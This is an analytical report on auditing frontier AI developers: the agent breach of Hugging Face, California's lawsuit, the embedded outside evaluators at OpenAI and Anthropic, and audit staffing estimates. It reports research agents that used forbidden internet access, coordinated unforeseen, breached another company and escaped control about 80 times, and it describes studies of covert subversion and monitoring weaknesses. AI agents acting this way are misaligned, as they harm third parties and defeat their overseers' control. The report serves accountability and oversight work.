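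OpenAI's new rules are easier to audit than a general duty to be careful. If a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning alerts staff to a serious problem, they are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An auditor can compare the time of each alert with the time of each pause. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

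By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models behind the breach. They later identified another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. An auditor with an independent list of running models might have found that version sooner.

### Would auditors have had the same blind spots?

Auditors might have made the same mistakes as the engineers. Four leading AI developers and a specialist security firm missed an open internet connection, and Anthropic looked for one only after OpenAI had announced its own failure. OpenAI says its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. An audit team would have learned about the threat from the same engineers, and perhaps recruited some of them. Few auditors in early 2026 are likely to have listed agents leaving messages for one another as a risk.

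The internal audit departments at Google and Meta didn't prevent the companies' evaluation incidents. This is weak evidence against internal audit, because those departments may never have examined a model evaluation. But it suggests that having an audit department isn't enough.

The objection is strongest for the Hugging Face breach, where the agents cooperated in a way their developers hadn't foreseen. It is much weaker for the tests at Irregular, because an auditor can check whether an internet connection is off without imagining how a model might misuse it. Auditors often find faults in work they understand less well than the people who do it, because they ask for proof of things everyone else takes for granted.

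One team at OpenAI had seen the forbidden internet access in May. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that the company has admitted it didn't monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. An auditor who hadn't thought of this concern could have learned of it by interviewing those researchers, then taken it to the board. This depends on researchers speaking frankly to auditors, which may be difficult if they expect their managers to find out.

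An auditor in March 2026 would have had dozens of possible checks to choose from and could not have known that internet access at one contractor would matter most. The connection check stands out because it takes little enough work to do in every test environment. Hiring hackers to attack them all would be impractical, and a team that had done it might have had no time left for escalation.

### California's lawsuit

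In a suit filed against OpenAI on 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable". His office's reason, according to the Los Angeles Times, is that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The suit also accuses the company of stonewalling the state's investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

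The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which NPR notes is more than the company has disclosed publicly. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they aren't 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

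OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also cited OpenAI's detailed published reports, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. He said that OpenAI would continue to cooperate with the attorney general (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

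He is right that other developers lost control of models too. But Anthropic, Meta and Google have described an open connection they didn't know about, whereas OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. In the statements quoted by NPR and the Associated Press, Pusateri neither disputes the figure of 80 nor explains it.

The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe at most $200,000, though a court might count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it tests models, which could cost it far more.

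The number 80 is hard to interpret without the list of cases, because "lost control" could cover anything from an agent that ignored an instruction inside a sealed environment to one that broke into another company. An auditor would ask OpenAI how it defines the term and, for each case, when it happened, when staff noticed it, and when they told the affected party and the board. If staff knew of even a few of these cases before July, the directors should have heard about them before the cyber evaluations restarted.

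## Outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, after the summer's evaluation incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. So far, the evaluators have narrower tasks than internal auditors would, and at OpenAI they have much less access than Altman promised. If they could see everything an employee sees and publish their findings, a developer's board might doubt that it also needed internal auditors.

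### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first round of assessments. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms from the parties' announcements:

| Assessor | Task | Length | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with a team of six | OpenAI may ask for redactions in Apollo's two public reports |
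| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Short pilot | The task is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | It can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Study models' inner workings to monitor and debug training | Short pilot | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

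(In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned rewards. Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions.)

ITPro reports that, depending on the task, assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved copies of unfinished models, and may talk to the staff responsible. Outside testing used to be narrower. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as evaluations of the company's models.

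Apollo's task is the closest to an audit because it starts from claims that could prove false. Apollo will check whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, whether demanding tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. If Apollo finds that training rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, even unintentionally, OpenAI can't claim that training gave its models no incentive to subvert control.

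METR may set its own priorities, but only within the one training run that the agreement covers. It had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour and had asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face breach. The records of a training run wouldn't show why an on-call team let a test continue after an alert, one of OpenAI's failures before the breach. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, without settling its scope.

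Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would learn how test results inform release decisions. Until then, as thezvi objects, none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For example, an assessor might notice that evaluators had counted 20 crashed attempts as failures, but it wouldn't be anyone's job to ask whether the executive who approved the release knew.

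### Anthropic's consultant and METR

Anthropic announced on 18 September that its first embedded evaluator would be Accenture, a large consultancy. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will have access "comparable to an employee's". They will be able to watch models in training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and talk to staff directly.

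The role Anthropic describes for an embedded evaluator resembles an internal auditor's and includes verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments. But most of the tasks it lists for Accenture are evaluations that don't require reading the minutes of release meetings: trying to make models misbehave, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards.

In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" as well, including office space, hardware and internal systems. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic's employees should share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures.

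Anthropic's arrangement looks considerably more open than OpenAI's. Anthropic shares by default and lists exceptions, whereas OpenAI agrees on a task and then grants the access it thinks the task needs. OpenAI's assessors could therefore miss a problem that nobody thought of when agreeing on the task. thezvi adds that they can't read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. An auditor tracing how staff passed a warning up to management would probably start there.

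Anthropic's exception for architectures could still matter a great deal. Some researchers at OpenAI worried that new architectures might make models harder to understand or control. If Anthropic adopted such a design, METR might see the model behave oddly without being allowed to learn why its reasoning had become harder to read. An internal auditor wouldn't share the design outside the company, so Anthropic would have less reason to withhold it.

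### Who chooses the assessors, and who pays them

The rules for internal auditors give the board power over who becomes head of audit, and treat restrictions on auditors' access to people as interference. OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors would do badly by both standards. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team and can choose which employees the team talks to. Apollo may suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI selects them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

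OpenAI has reason to vet assessors, since one could carry its secrets to a competitor. But security doesn't require it to choose whom they interview, because the interviewees are already its employees. OpenAI could let assessors speak to anyone who worked on the model and give a written reason for any refusal. The board's safety committee could then review the refusals and see, for example, whether OpenAI had rejected a proposed assessor for failing a background check or for publishing harsh criticism.

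Payment is a bigger problem at Anthropic, which will fund Accenture's work directly. Anthropic admits that this isn't ideal and thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. Stanciuc (2026) highlights this contradiction in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic and Accenture also each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this kind of evaluation, or at least $400 million a year combined. Accenture plans to work for other developers too, so not all of that money would pay for checking Anthropic.

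On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes their minimum conditions: AI developers shouldn't own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and its pay shouldn't depend on what it finds.

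Accenture seems to fail the second condition. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture to sell services built on its Claude models, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude. If Faculty's evaluators found that a new Claude model ignored instructions when running unsupervised, publishing the finding could cost their Accenture colleagues sales to companies about to install the model. Faculty's staff may be honest and work separately from the sales teams, but a board that held them to the usual standard for auditors would want assurance from another firm.

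Anthropic defends its use of Accenture by saying that the firm understands how businesses use AI. That knowledge is useful for testing safeguards, but much of it comes from the commercial work that creates the conflict of interest. Having Accenture assess Anthropic's main competitor instead wouldn't help much, because Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025).

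The smaller assessors have fewer obvious ties, but they still have some. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic expected METR to fund its embedded work itself. Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question METR's independence because of its links with Anthropic's investors and staff. These links would matter more if METR compared Anthropic with OpenAI than if it reported a fault that anyone with the logs could confirm.

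According to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, Apollo is a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose, and offers a tool called Watcher that monitors AI coding agents. If Apollo sells such tools to a developer it assesses, it has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer. It could also be biased toward negative findings, since a finding that developers can't reliably monitor their own agents might help it sell Watcher. An assessor with something to sell should disclose this in its report and say whether the developer is a customer.

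Goodfire has a different conflict because it will help OpenAI's researchers debug training and improve alignment, a role thezvi compares to contract work for OpenAI. The IIA's 12-month rule would bar an internal auditor who had done this from giving assurance on the same training. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but OpenAI shouldn't present it as an independent check of the result. thezvi also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. This suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it could become a takeover target again.

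The letter's conditions rule out pay that depends on findings, but an evaluator on a short contract may still soften a report in the hope of getting another. OpenAI's assessors have a similar incentive even if OpenAI never pays them, because it decides who gets access next time.

### What reaches the public

Outsiders have one large advantage over internal auditors: they can tell the public what they found. Their terms vary a lot:

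| Work | What the public can learn | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research's pilot at OpenAI | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Redactions, which the assessors couldn't independently disclose |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Methods, conclusions and limitations, in two reports | Redactions of confidential material, whose effect Apollo may explain |
| METR's review of Claude Opus 5.5 | A summary | A chance to edit the summary, with METR approving the final text |

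CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the pilot, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood, another non-profit that studies AI safety, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. The pilot's terms didn't guarantee that readers of the public summary would learn whether OpenAI had removed something important. Apollo's terms are clearly better. OpenAI has agreed not to ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can say how each redaction affects its conclusions.

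Apollo's rule on interviews is stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it another way, such as from server logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it makes events that left no record hard to report, and missing records are often a sign of poor control.

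Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR reviewed Opus 5.5 unpaid, so METR was under less commercial pressure. Auditors also normally let a company correct a draft. But the review covered only whether the model could speed up AI research, and METR stated that the summary didn't assess alignment. Someone who knew only that METR had reviewed the model could easily mistake the review for a general approval.

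An internal auditor could make redactions more trustworthy. Only people who have seen the full report can tell whether OpenAI removed a paragraph to protect a secret or to avoid embarrassment, and the managers who request redactions have a stake in the answer. The chief audit executive could compare each redaction with the reason given for it and report any doubtful ones to the board. The assessor could then publish how many redactions the chief audit executive had questioned, without revealing their content.

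### Three investigators and six days

Outside assessors may have little time, as the investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows. Mother Jones reports that two people from METR and one from another non-profit carried it out. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. If all three attended throughout, they had 18 person-days on site. Gomez and colleagues' sample plan allows 100 days for auditing a single hacking test, although the investigators could presumably also work off site.

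The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves. They wrote that they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement and reliability were significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' work often lacked key details or was wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. He also said the team had no good way to understand what large groups of cooperating agents were doing and why.

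Delegating to agents was still reasonable, because an agent that misses some of the evidence is better than a human who never gets to it. The investigators were open about this weakness, but it is hard to know how much the agents missed.

Suppose AI agents sort 10,000 transcripts and flag 200 as serious. Humans can read all 200 and discard the false alarms, but they won't find any serious cases among the other 9,800 that way. If 1% of those were serious, a person who read 100 of them at random would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing every serious case. Reading 300 would cut that chance to about 5%. At 15 minutes per transcript, reading 300 would take 75 hours, about half of 18 eight-hour days. With the 200 flagged transcripts to read as well, the investigators would have little time left for interviews. Transcripts of agents that worked for hours could take much longer to read.

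Internal auditors would face the same volume of records and would probably use AI agents too. But they could measure the agents' error rate once, correct the agents' instructions and reuse the corrected instructions on the next release. They could also plant known examples of misbehaviour in the records to see whether the agents find them. An outside team with six days has little opportunity to do this.

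Small teams can achieve a lot when they have a narrow question. In the July and August pilot, two researchers found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in about three weeks, which is 32 person-days if both worked every weekday. Apollo's team will have six people. If all six work full time for four months, they will spend two person-years on one kind of risk at one developer.

METR, Apollo and Transluce seem too small to do this at every leading developer, all of which have promised outside checks. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. Accenture could supply many more people than a non-profit can, which is probably the best argument for choosing it. But its consultants would need to learn how to test advanced models, and few people could teach them.

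### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. It suspected them of leaking information about its model architectures to an outside safety researcher. According to Hindustan Times, security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had set their messages to the outside researcher to disappear.

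OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, and "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute its account and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak says OpenAI told him he had breached its trust by contacting a third party through unapproved channels. He and Balesni believe OpenAI dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC story reproduced in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI rejected that description and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

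These accounts don't establish who is right. OpenAI could have had good grounds to dismiss the researchers if they passed on secret designs, even to someone who worked on safety. If they only discussed safety concerns through the wrong app, dismissal seems very harsh. The disappearing messages fit either version, since people use them both to hide wrongdoing and to keep ordinary conversations private.

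The dismissals may make outside assessments less reliable whichever account is true. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to third parties. If an engineer reports no problems, an assessor can't then tell whether there were none or the engineer was holding back. All three dismissed employees had worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face breach, so the remaining staff could easily connect helping assessors with losing a job, even if OpenAI never intended it.

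OpenAI could make employees less afraid to talk to assessors by listing what they may disclose and promising not to punish anyone who stays within the list. Employees could also take concerns to internal auditors, as Schuett suggests, and the company couldn't reasonably treat that as a leak. If an engineer was worried that a new architecture was risky, the auditors could ask the board to let an outside specialist examine it.

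But internal auditors are also employees, and the dismissals show how quickly a company can remove employees it no longer trusts. An auditor who questioned a profitable release would need better protection than the three researchers had. The IIA's rule on dismissing the head of audit wouldn't cover the rest of the audit team, who should be able to appeal to the board.

### Could outsiders replace internal audit?

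Supporters of outside auditing argue that someone the public trusts has to examine details about safety and security in private, because many of them are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret, so publishing more information isn't enough. A proposal from January 2026 sets out four AI Assurance Levels for such audits, from AAL-1, for audits of a system over a limited period, to AAL-4, for continuous checking that should hold up even against deception.

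The levels would help readers tell a six-week review of selected tests from a thorough audit, since both can be described as "independently assessed". OpenAI's current agreements cover limited periods and selected evidence, so they are much closer to the bottom of the scale than the top. A developer can't get near AAL-4 if it chooses which employees the auditor meets.

Outsiders can persuade the public more easily than internal auditors can, and they can compare several companies. If a board ignores an internal auditor's warning, the auditor may have nobody else to tell, while Apollo can publish its conclusion. Outsiders may also notice problems that everyone inside has come to accept. The two researchers in the pilot found weaknesses in monitoring that OpenAI's staff hadn't fixed.

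Events after the pilot support the case for internal auditors. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the repairs. Colorado's IT office had also reported repairs as finished, and its auditors disagreed with every such claim they described publicly. An internal auditor at OpenAI could retest the patches the following week and again after the next change to the monitoring system, while an outside team could do so only if OpenAI invited it back.

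Internal auditors can also cover events between outside assessments. A four-month engagement lasts about as long as the interval between major releases that Gomez and colleagues cite, so Apollo might see one release and miss the next two before anyone arranges another visit, while internal auditors would be there for all three. They could also check whether the company gave the assessors everything it had agreed to provide. By comparing the files handed over with the complete list, they could find missing logs that an outsider couldn't easily detect.

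An outside firm can serve as the internal audit function. The board would have to hire it, give it access to everything all year, approve a plan that covered release decisions as well as models, and pay it to retest whatever the company fixes. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes fairly close to meeting the access condition. OpenAI's agreements don't meet these conditions. Accenture would have to give up its other business with Anthropic before it could take on this role.

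For now, co-sourcing looks like the better choice. A head of audit could start with the weaknesses METR and Redwood reported in OpenAI's monitoring and check which of the patches work.

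## How many auditors a developer would need

A head of audit, in-house or co-sourced, has to ask the board for a specific number of people. They can copy the staffing of other organisations, or list the year's audits, estimate the total hours and divide by the hours one person can work. For a hypothetical large developer, estimating the hours suggests about eight people for model evaluations and deployment controls, though five or ten would also be defensible. Copying other organisations gives a company with Anthropic's workforce between 8 and 51 auditors, most of whom would probably work on other areas.

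### Borrowing a ratio

The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026) has recent headcounts. It surveyed heads of internal audit in late 2025 and gives average team sizes in full-time equivalents, including outside staff. It groups employers into size bands, so any ratio per thousand employees is rough. The ratios below for the two middle bands assume that the average employer is at the midpoint of its band:

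| Employees | Average team, all sectors | Per thousand employees | Average team, financial services | Per thousand employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 or fewer | 7.7 | Over 1.5 | 8.8 | Over 1.7 |
| 5,001–10,000 | 17.0 | About 2.3 | 51.0 | About 6.8 |
| 10,001–50,000 | 27.7 | About 0.9 | 104.6 | About 3.5 |
| Over 50,000 | 72.8 | Under 1.5 | 320.0 | Under 6.4 |

The survey doesn't separate banks from other financial firms, though banks are probably the closest comparison for an AI developer because their failures can badly hurt people outside the company.

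With about 5,300 employees, Anthropic would have 12 auditors at 2.3 per thousand and 36 at the financial ratio. But its headcount is just above 5,000, the line between two size bands. The average financial firm has 8.8 auditors in the band below that line and 51 in the band above it, though a company doesn't need six times as many auditors as soon as it passes 5,000 employees.

The figures for larger financial firms also come from few companies. The survey covered about 97 financial firms, which averaged 23.1 auditors overall. An average that low means at least two thirds of the firms were in the smallest band, so at most about 33 were in the other three bands combined.

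A few very large teams can also raise an average. The IIA's *Internal Audit Is an Affordable, High-Value Investor Protection*, a lobbying document, gives medians of 6, 8 and 11 auditors for three groups of US listed companies, the largest with sales of around $10 billion. The Foundation's average for listed companies outside finance is 21.

### Why a ratio misleads

The number of employees is a poor guide to how many dangerous models a company has, though it is a reasonable guide to how much payroll, purchasing and expenses there is to audit. At 2.3 auditors per thousand employees, a developer with 500 staff would get about one. Yet it might run the same hacking tests as a developer ten times its size, and a mistake in those tests could do just as much harm.

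Audit teams don't grow in proportion to the workforce, even at ordinary companies. Eulerich and Lohmann (2022), in *Information Asymmetries and Intra-Company Monitoring*, analysed survey answers from heads of audit at 283 Austrian, German and Swiss companies. They found that team size was linked to the number of employees and of subsidiaries, but that each link became stronger or weaker at certain thresholds. A single ratio can't describe this pattern, and earlier studies that fitted straight lines would have missed it.

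The headcounts also include auditors who work on unrelated subjects. Heads of audit across all sectors told the Internal Audit Foundation that they allocated 9% of their audit plans to cybersecurity and 8% to other IT. Together, that is about three people in a team of 17. Companies that apply the Sarbanes-Oxley Act allocated 30% to financial reporting.

A benchmark also shows only what companies have, which may not be enough. In the same survey, 30% of heads of audit said their funding was insufficient for their responsibilities, up from 22% a year earlier. They have an interest in saying so, but a developer that matched the average could well have too few auditors.

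Different benchmarks can suggest very different internal audit budgets. IIA-Australia's *Resourcing Internal Audit* (2022) describes a government agency that spent $3.8 million a year on internal audit. Comparisons with similar agencies in other states and with published benchmarks suggested budgets from $3.2 million to $9.1 million, so the agency could look slightly overfunded or badly underfunded. IIA-Australia concludes that there is no simple formula and that benchmarks should be only one factor in the decision.

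A ratio is still useful as a warning. If a developer with 5,300 employees had only two internal auditors, its directors should ask why it had far fewer than other companies of its size. But if it had 17, they would need to know what those people did before being reassured by the number.

### Counting the work

The other method uses a simple formula:

**Staff needed = sum of (audits a year × hours per audit) ÷ productive hours per person**

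Suppose a large developer wants a team that covers only its model evaluations and deployment controls, leaving its accounts to other auditors. Every input in this example is an assumption:

| Work | Assumed number a year | Assumed hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| System audits, such as weight security or misuse filters | 8 | 500 | 4,000 |
| Governance audits, such as how warnings reach the board | 4 | 300 | 1,200 |
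| Urgent reviews | 3 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Follow-up of earlier findings | – | – | 1,000 |
| **Total** | | | **7,400** |

If each auditor works 1,800 hours a year and spends 70% of them on audits and the rest on training, planning and meetings, each has 1,260 hours a year for audits. This core work would therefore need 5.9 people.

The core work doesn't yet include checking the evaluations and decisions behind new models. The developer could add this in two ways. Under a release plan, auditors examine every new model. At 16 releases a year and 600 hours each, this adds 9,600 hours and brings the total to 17,000, or 13.5 people. Under a process plan, auditors review how the developer tests and approves models, using recent releases as samples. Four reviews a year at 600 hours each add 2,400 hours, for a total of 9,800, or 7.8 people.

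If the board paid for only four people, they would have 5,040 productive hours, about half of what the process plan needs. Illinois's IT department completed a similar share of its planned audits. The head of audit might keep the four process audits, the three urgent reviews and the follow-up work, which take 4,600 hours. That would leave time for one governance audit and no system audits, so nobody would check the security of the model weights or whether the misuse filter was on.

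### Which assumptions matter most

The hours per audit are hard to estimate because nobody has published figures from an AI developer. Page and Rising (2025), in *Internal Audit Benchmarks*, surveyed 79 US healthcare organisations. Only about one in eight averaged 400 hours or more per assurance project, so 500 or 600 hours looks high. But Gomez and colleagues' illustrative plan allows 100 days, or about 800 hours, for auditing a hacking test. An audit of a hospital's billing is probably a poor guide to an audit of a model, since the hospital's auditors have done similar work many times.

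The process plan would drop to 5.3 people if every audit and urgent review took 300 hours. It would rise to 10.3 if the system and process audits took 800 hours and the other assumptions stayed the same.

The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Change | Release plan | Process plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 people | 7.8 people |
| Audits of releases or of the release process take 50% longer | 17.3 | 8.7 |
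| System audits take 50% longer | 15.1 | 9.4 |
| Governance audits take 50% longer | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Urgent reviews take 50% longer | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Follow-up takes 50% longer | 13.9 | 8.2 |
| Auditors spend 50% of their time on audits instead of 70% | 18.9 | 10.9 |

Productive time has the largest effect in both plans because it applies to every hour of work, and it is easy to overestimate. Among healthcare organisations with revenue of $5 billion to $10 billion, the most common audit budget in Page and Rising's survey was 10,000 to 14,999 hours, and the most common team had 10 to 14 people. These weren't necessarily the same organisations, but the figures suggest roughly 1,000 hours per person. At that rate, the process plan needs 9.8 people. New auditors at an AI developer might work fewer productive hours in their first year because they would have to learn how the company tests its models.

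The estimates may also be wrong in the same direction. If system audits take 50% longer than expected because the records are messy, the other audits will probably overrun too. If all the work took 50% longer, the process plan would need 11.7 people and the release plan 20.2.

Still, the choice between the two plans changes the number of people needed by 5.7, more than changing any single input in the table does. That difference depends on what counts as a release. Gomez and colleagues cite one major release about every 110 days, or three to four a year. If auditors examined only those, the release plan would take slightly less work than the process plan. At 16 releases a year, it takes 73% more. A head of audit should therefore settle which models need a separate audit before arguing about the hours for each one.

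### Auditing releases or the release process

Sixteen releases a year is close to Anthropic's recent pace. It announced five models between 9 June and 28 September 2026, at intervals of 45, 39, 21 and 6 days, a rate of about 13 a year. An auditor would also want to count models that only the company's own staff use.

A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, or 42 to 56 days. Suppose auditors had started one on the day of each announcement:

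| Announcement | Six-week review ends | Eight-week review ends | Next announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | 21 July | 4 August | 24 July |
| 24 July | 4 September | 18 September | 1 September |
| 1 September | 13 October | 27 October | 22 September |
| 22 September | 3 November | 17 November | 28 September |

Only one review would have finished before the next announcement, and only if it took six weeks. By 28 September, three reviews would have been running at once. If each took 600 hours spread over six weeks, the three would need about 12 people, although the release audits need 7.6 on average over the year. The developer would have to employ people who were idle at quieter times, or borrow specialists at short notice from firms whose other clients might be just as busy.

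Starting the audit before the announcement would help, because a developer has a model for some time before making it public. But an auditor can't check the final test results or the release decision until they exist, which may be only days before the launch. The developer could delay the release until the audit is over, which may be worthwhile for a model with much more dangerous capabilities than its predecessors. Doing this for every minor update would give managers a strong reason to demand shorter audits.

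Findings about the release process also stay useful longer than findings about one model. If an audit leads the company to adopt a rule for counting crashed test runs, the rule improves the testing of every later model. The release process will change too, but probably less often than every three weeks.

However, a process audit can easily miss a single bad release. If a developer makes four releases a quarter and auditors sample one at random, they have a 25% chance of picking the one where somebody skipped a test. If they sample two, the chance is 50%. Managers could also follow every step of a process that no longer suits the model. For instance, a test designed for a chatbot may reveal little about a model that works for days with other copies of itself. And if auditors visit once a quarter, a faulty release could be in use for almost three months before they see its records.

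The head of audit could reduce these problems by choosing the sample by risk. The sample should include any model that came close to a safety threshold, had a capability that earlier models lacked, or was released under unusual time pressure. Two full release audits a year on top of the process plan would bring the team to 8.7 people.

A short check of every release would take even less time. An auditor could confirm that the tested model was the one released, the required tests had finished, and the right person had approved the result before launch. If this took 20 hours per model, checking all 16 would take 320 hours, or about a quarter of one person's year. The check wouldn't show whether the tests were good, but it would catch a skipped test or a missing approval within days.

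### Do larger or better teams have fewer failures?

The formula can show how many people it takes to finish an audit plan, but not whether finishing it prevents failures. The closest evidence comes from financial reporting, where US rules require companies to disclose material weaknesses in their controls.

*The role of the internal audit function* (Lin, Pizzini and colleagues, 2011) compared these disclosures with features of the audit teams at 214 firms. Firms disclosed fewer weaknesses if their auditors were better educated, built quality checks into their work, audited financial reporting, or monitored whether managers had fixed earlier problems. The link with monitoring is a reason to keep the example's 1,000 hours for follow-up, which a busy head of audit might cut first.

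But some practices that sound just as good, such as grading each audit and coordinating with the external auditors, went with more disclosed weaknesses. Lin and colleagues suggest that these practices help companies find weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden. A good audit team can lower the number of disclosed weaknesses by preventing some failures and raise it by uncovering others, so the number is an awkward measure of quality.

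*Internal Audit Competency and Financial Reporting Quality*, a later study that looked at size directly, followed individual auditors over time through their LinkedIn profiles. Companies with larger, more experienced and better educated audit teams had better financial reporting. Companies with more competent teams also had fewer material weaknesses and fewer misstatements in their accounts.

Neither study shows that hiring more auditors would improve a company's controls. Well-run companies may hire better auditors, which would make internal audit look more effective than it is.

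Failures can also lead companies to hire auditors, which would have the opposite effect on the figures. *Internal Audit Competency Changes in Response to Financial Reporting Quality Failures*, which also used LinkedIn data, found that audit teams became significantly more competent in the year after a company disclosed a weakness or corrected its accounts. A researcher who looked at such a company only once might see a strong team and a recent failure, and wrongly conclude that strong teams don't help.

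Job advertisements show the same reaction. Ege reports in *The demand for internal auditors in response to accounting and operational failures* that US companies' demand for internal auditors rose by an average of 11.5% after such failures became public. George Mason University (2023) describes what seems to be an earlier version of this research, which found a 9.6% increase in the following year. It adds that the effect appeared only after severe failures, and that demand also rose at companies that shared directors with the one that had failed. Directors who saw what went wrong at one company may have worried about another.

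Ege's most useful result is that companies that responded to an accounting failure by advertising for at least one internal auditor were 20.7% less likely to have another failure than companies that didn't. If the usual chance of a second failure were 10%, this would cut it to about 8%. That is a worthwhile reduction, and comparing companies that all had an accounting failure is fairer than comparing them with companies that had none.

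It still doesn't show that hiring auditors caused the improvement. A company that advertises for an auditor after a scandal may also replace its finance chief and buy better software, and either change could explain the improvement. The benefit also depended on support from a strong board, so an AI developer whose directors ignored its auditors might gain little from hiring more.

These results make it reasonable to expect some benefit from a larger team, but they can't justify choosing 7.8 people over four. Ege's comparison concerns advertising at least one job, so it doesn't show how much a fifth or tenth auditor adds. All the outcomes also concern financial accounts, where auditors have decades of experience and detailed rules. The benefit at an AI developer could be smaller because auditors don't yet know what a good evaluation looks like, or larger because the first few checks would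 catch obvious faults that nobody has looked for.

The evidence on education and competence is a reason to be careful about filling posts just to reach a target. Schuett also cites Stoel and colleagues (2012), who name auditors' technical competence as a factor in the quality of IT audits. A developer that could find only five people able to question a dangerous-capability test would probably do better to hire those five and buy in the remaining hours than to hire eight generalists. Healthcare organisations often buy in audit work. In Page and Rising's survey, 49% of them used outside firms for some IT audits, and only 9% did all their audits alone.

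### Would AI tools cut the hours?

AI tools could save auditors a lot of reading by searching test logs, matching approvals to releases, and drafting lists of missing records. But there seem to be no good measurements of how many hours this saves, so any estimate needs more assumptions.

Suppose auditors spend 40% of their hours gathering and sorting evidence, and AI tools halve that. The process plan would then take 20% fewer hours, reducing the team needed from 7.8 people to 6.2. If checking the tools' output took half the time saved, the team would need 7.0 people. Even if the tools did all the gathering and sorting without any mistakes, the remaining work would take 4.7 people, so under these assumptions a team of four still couldn't finish the plan.

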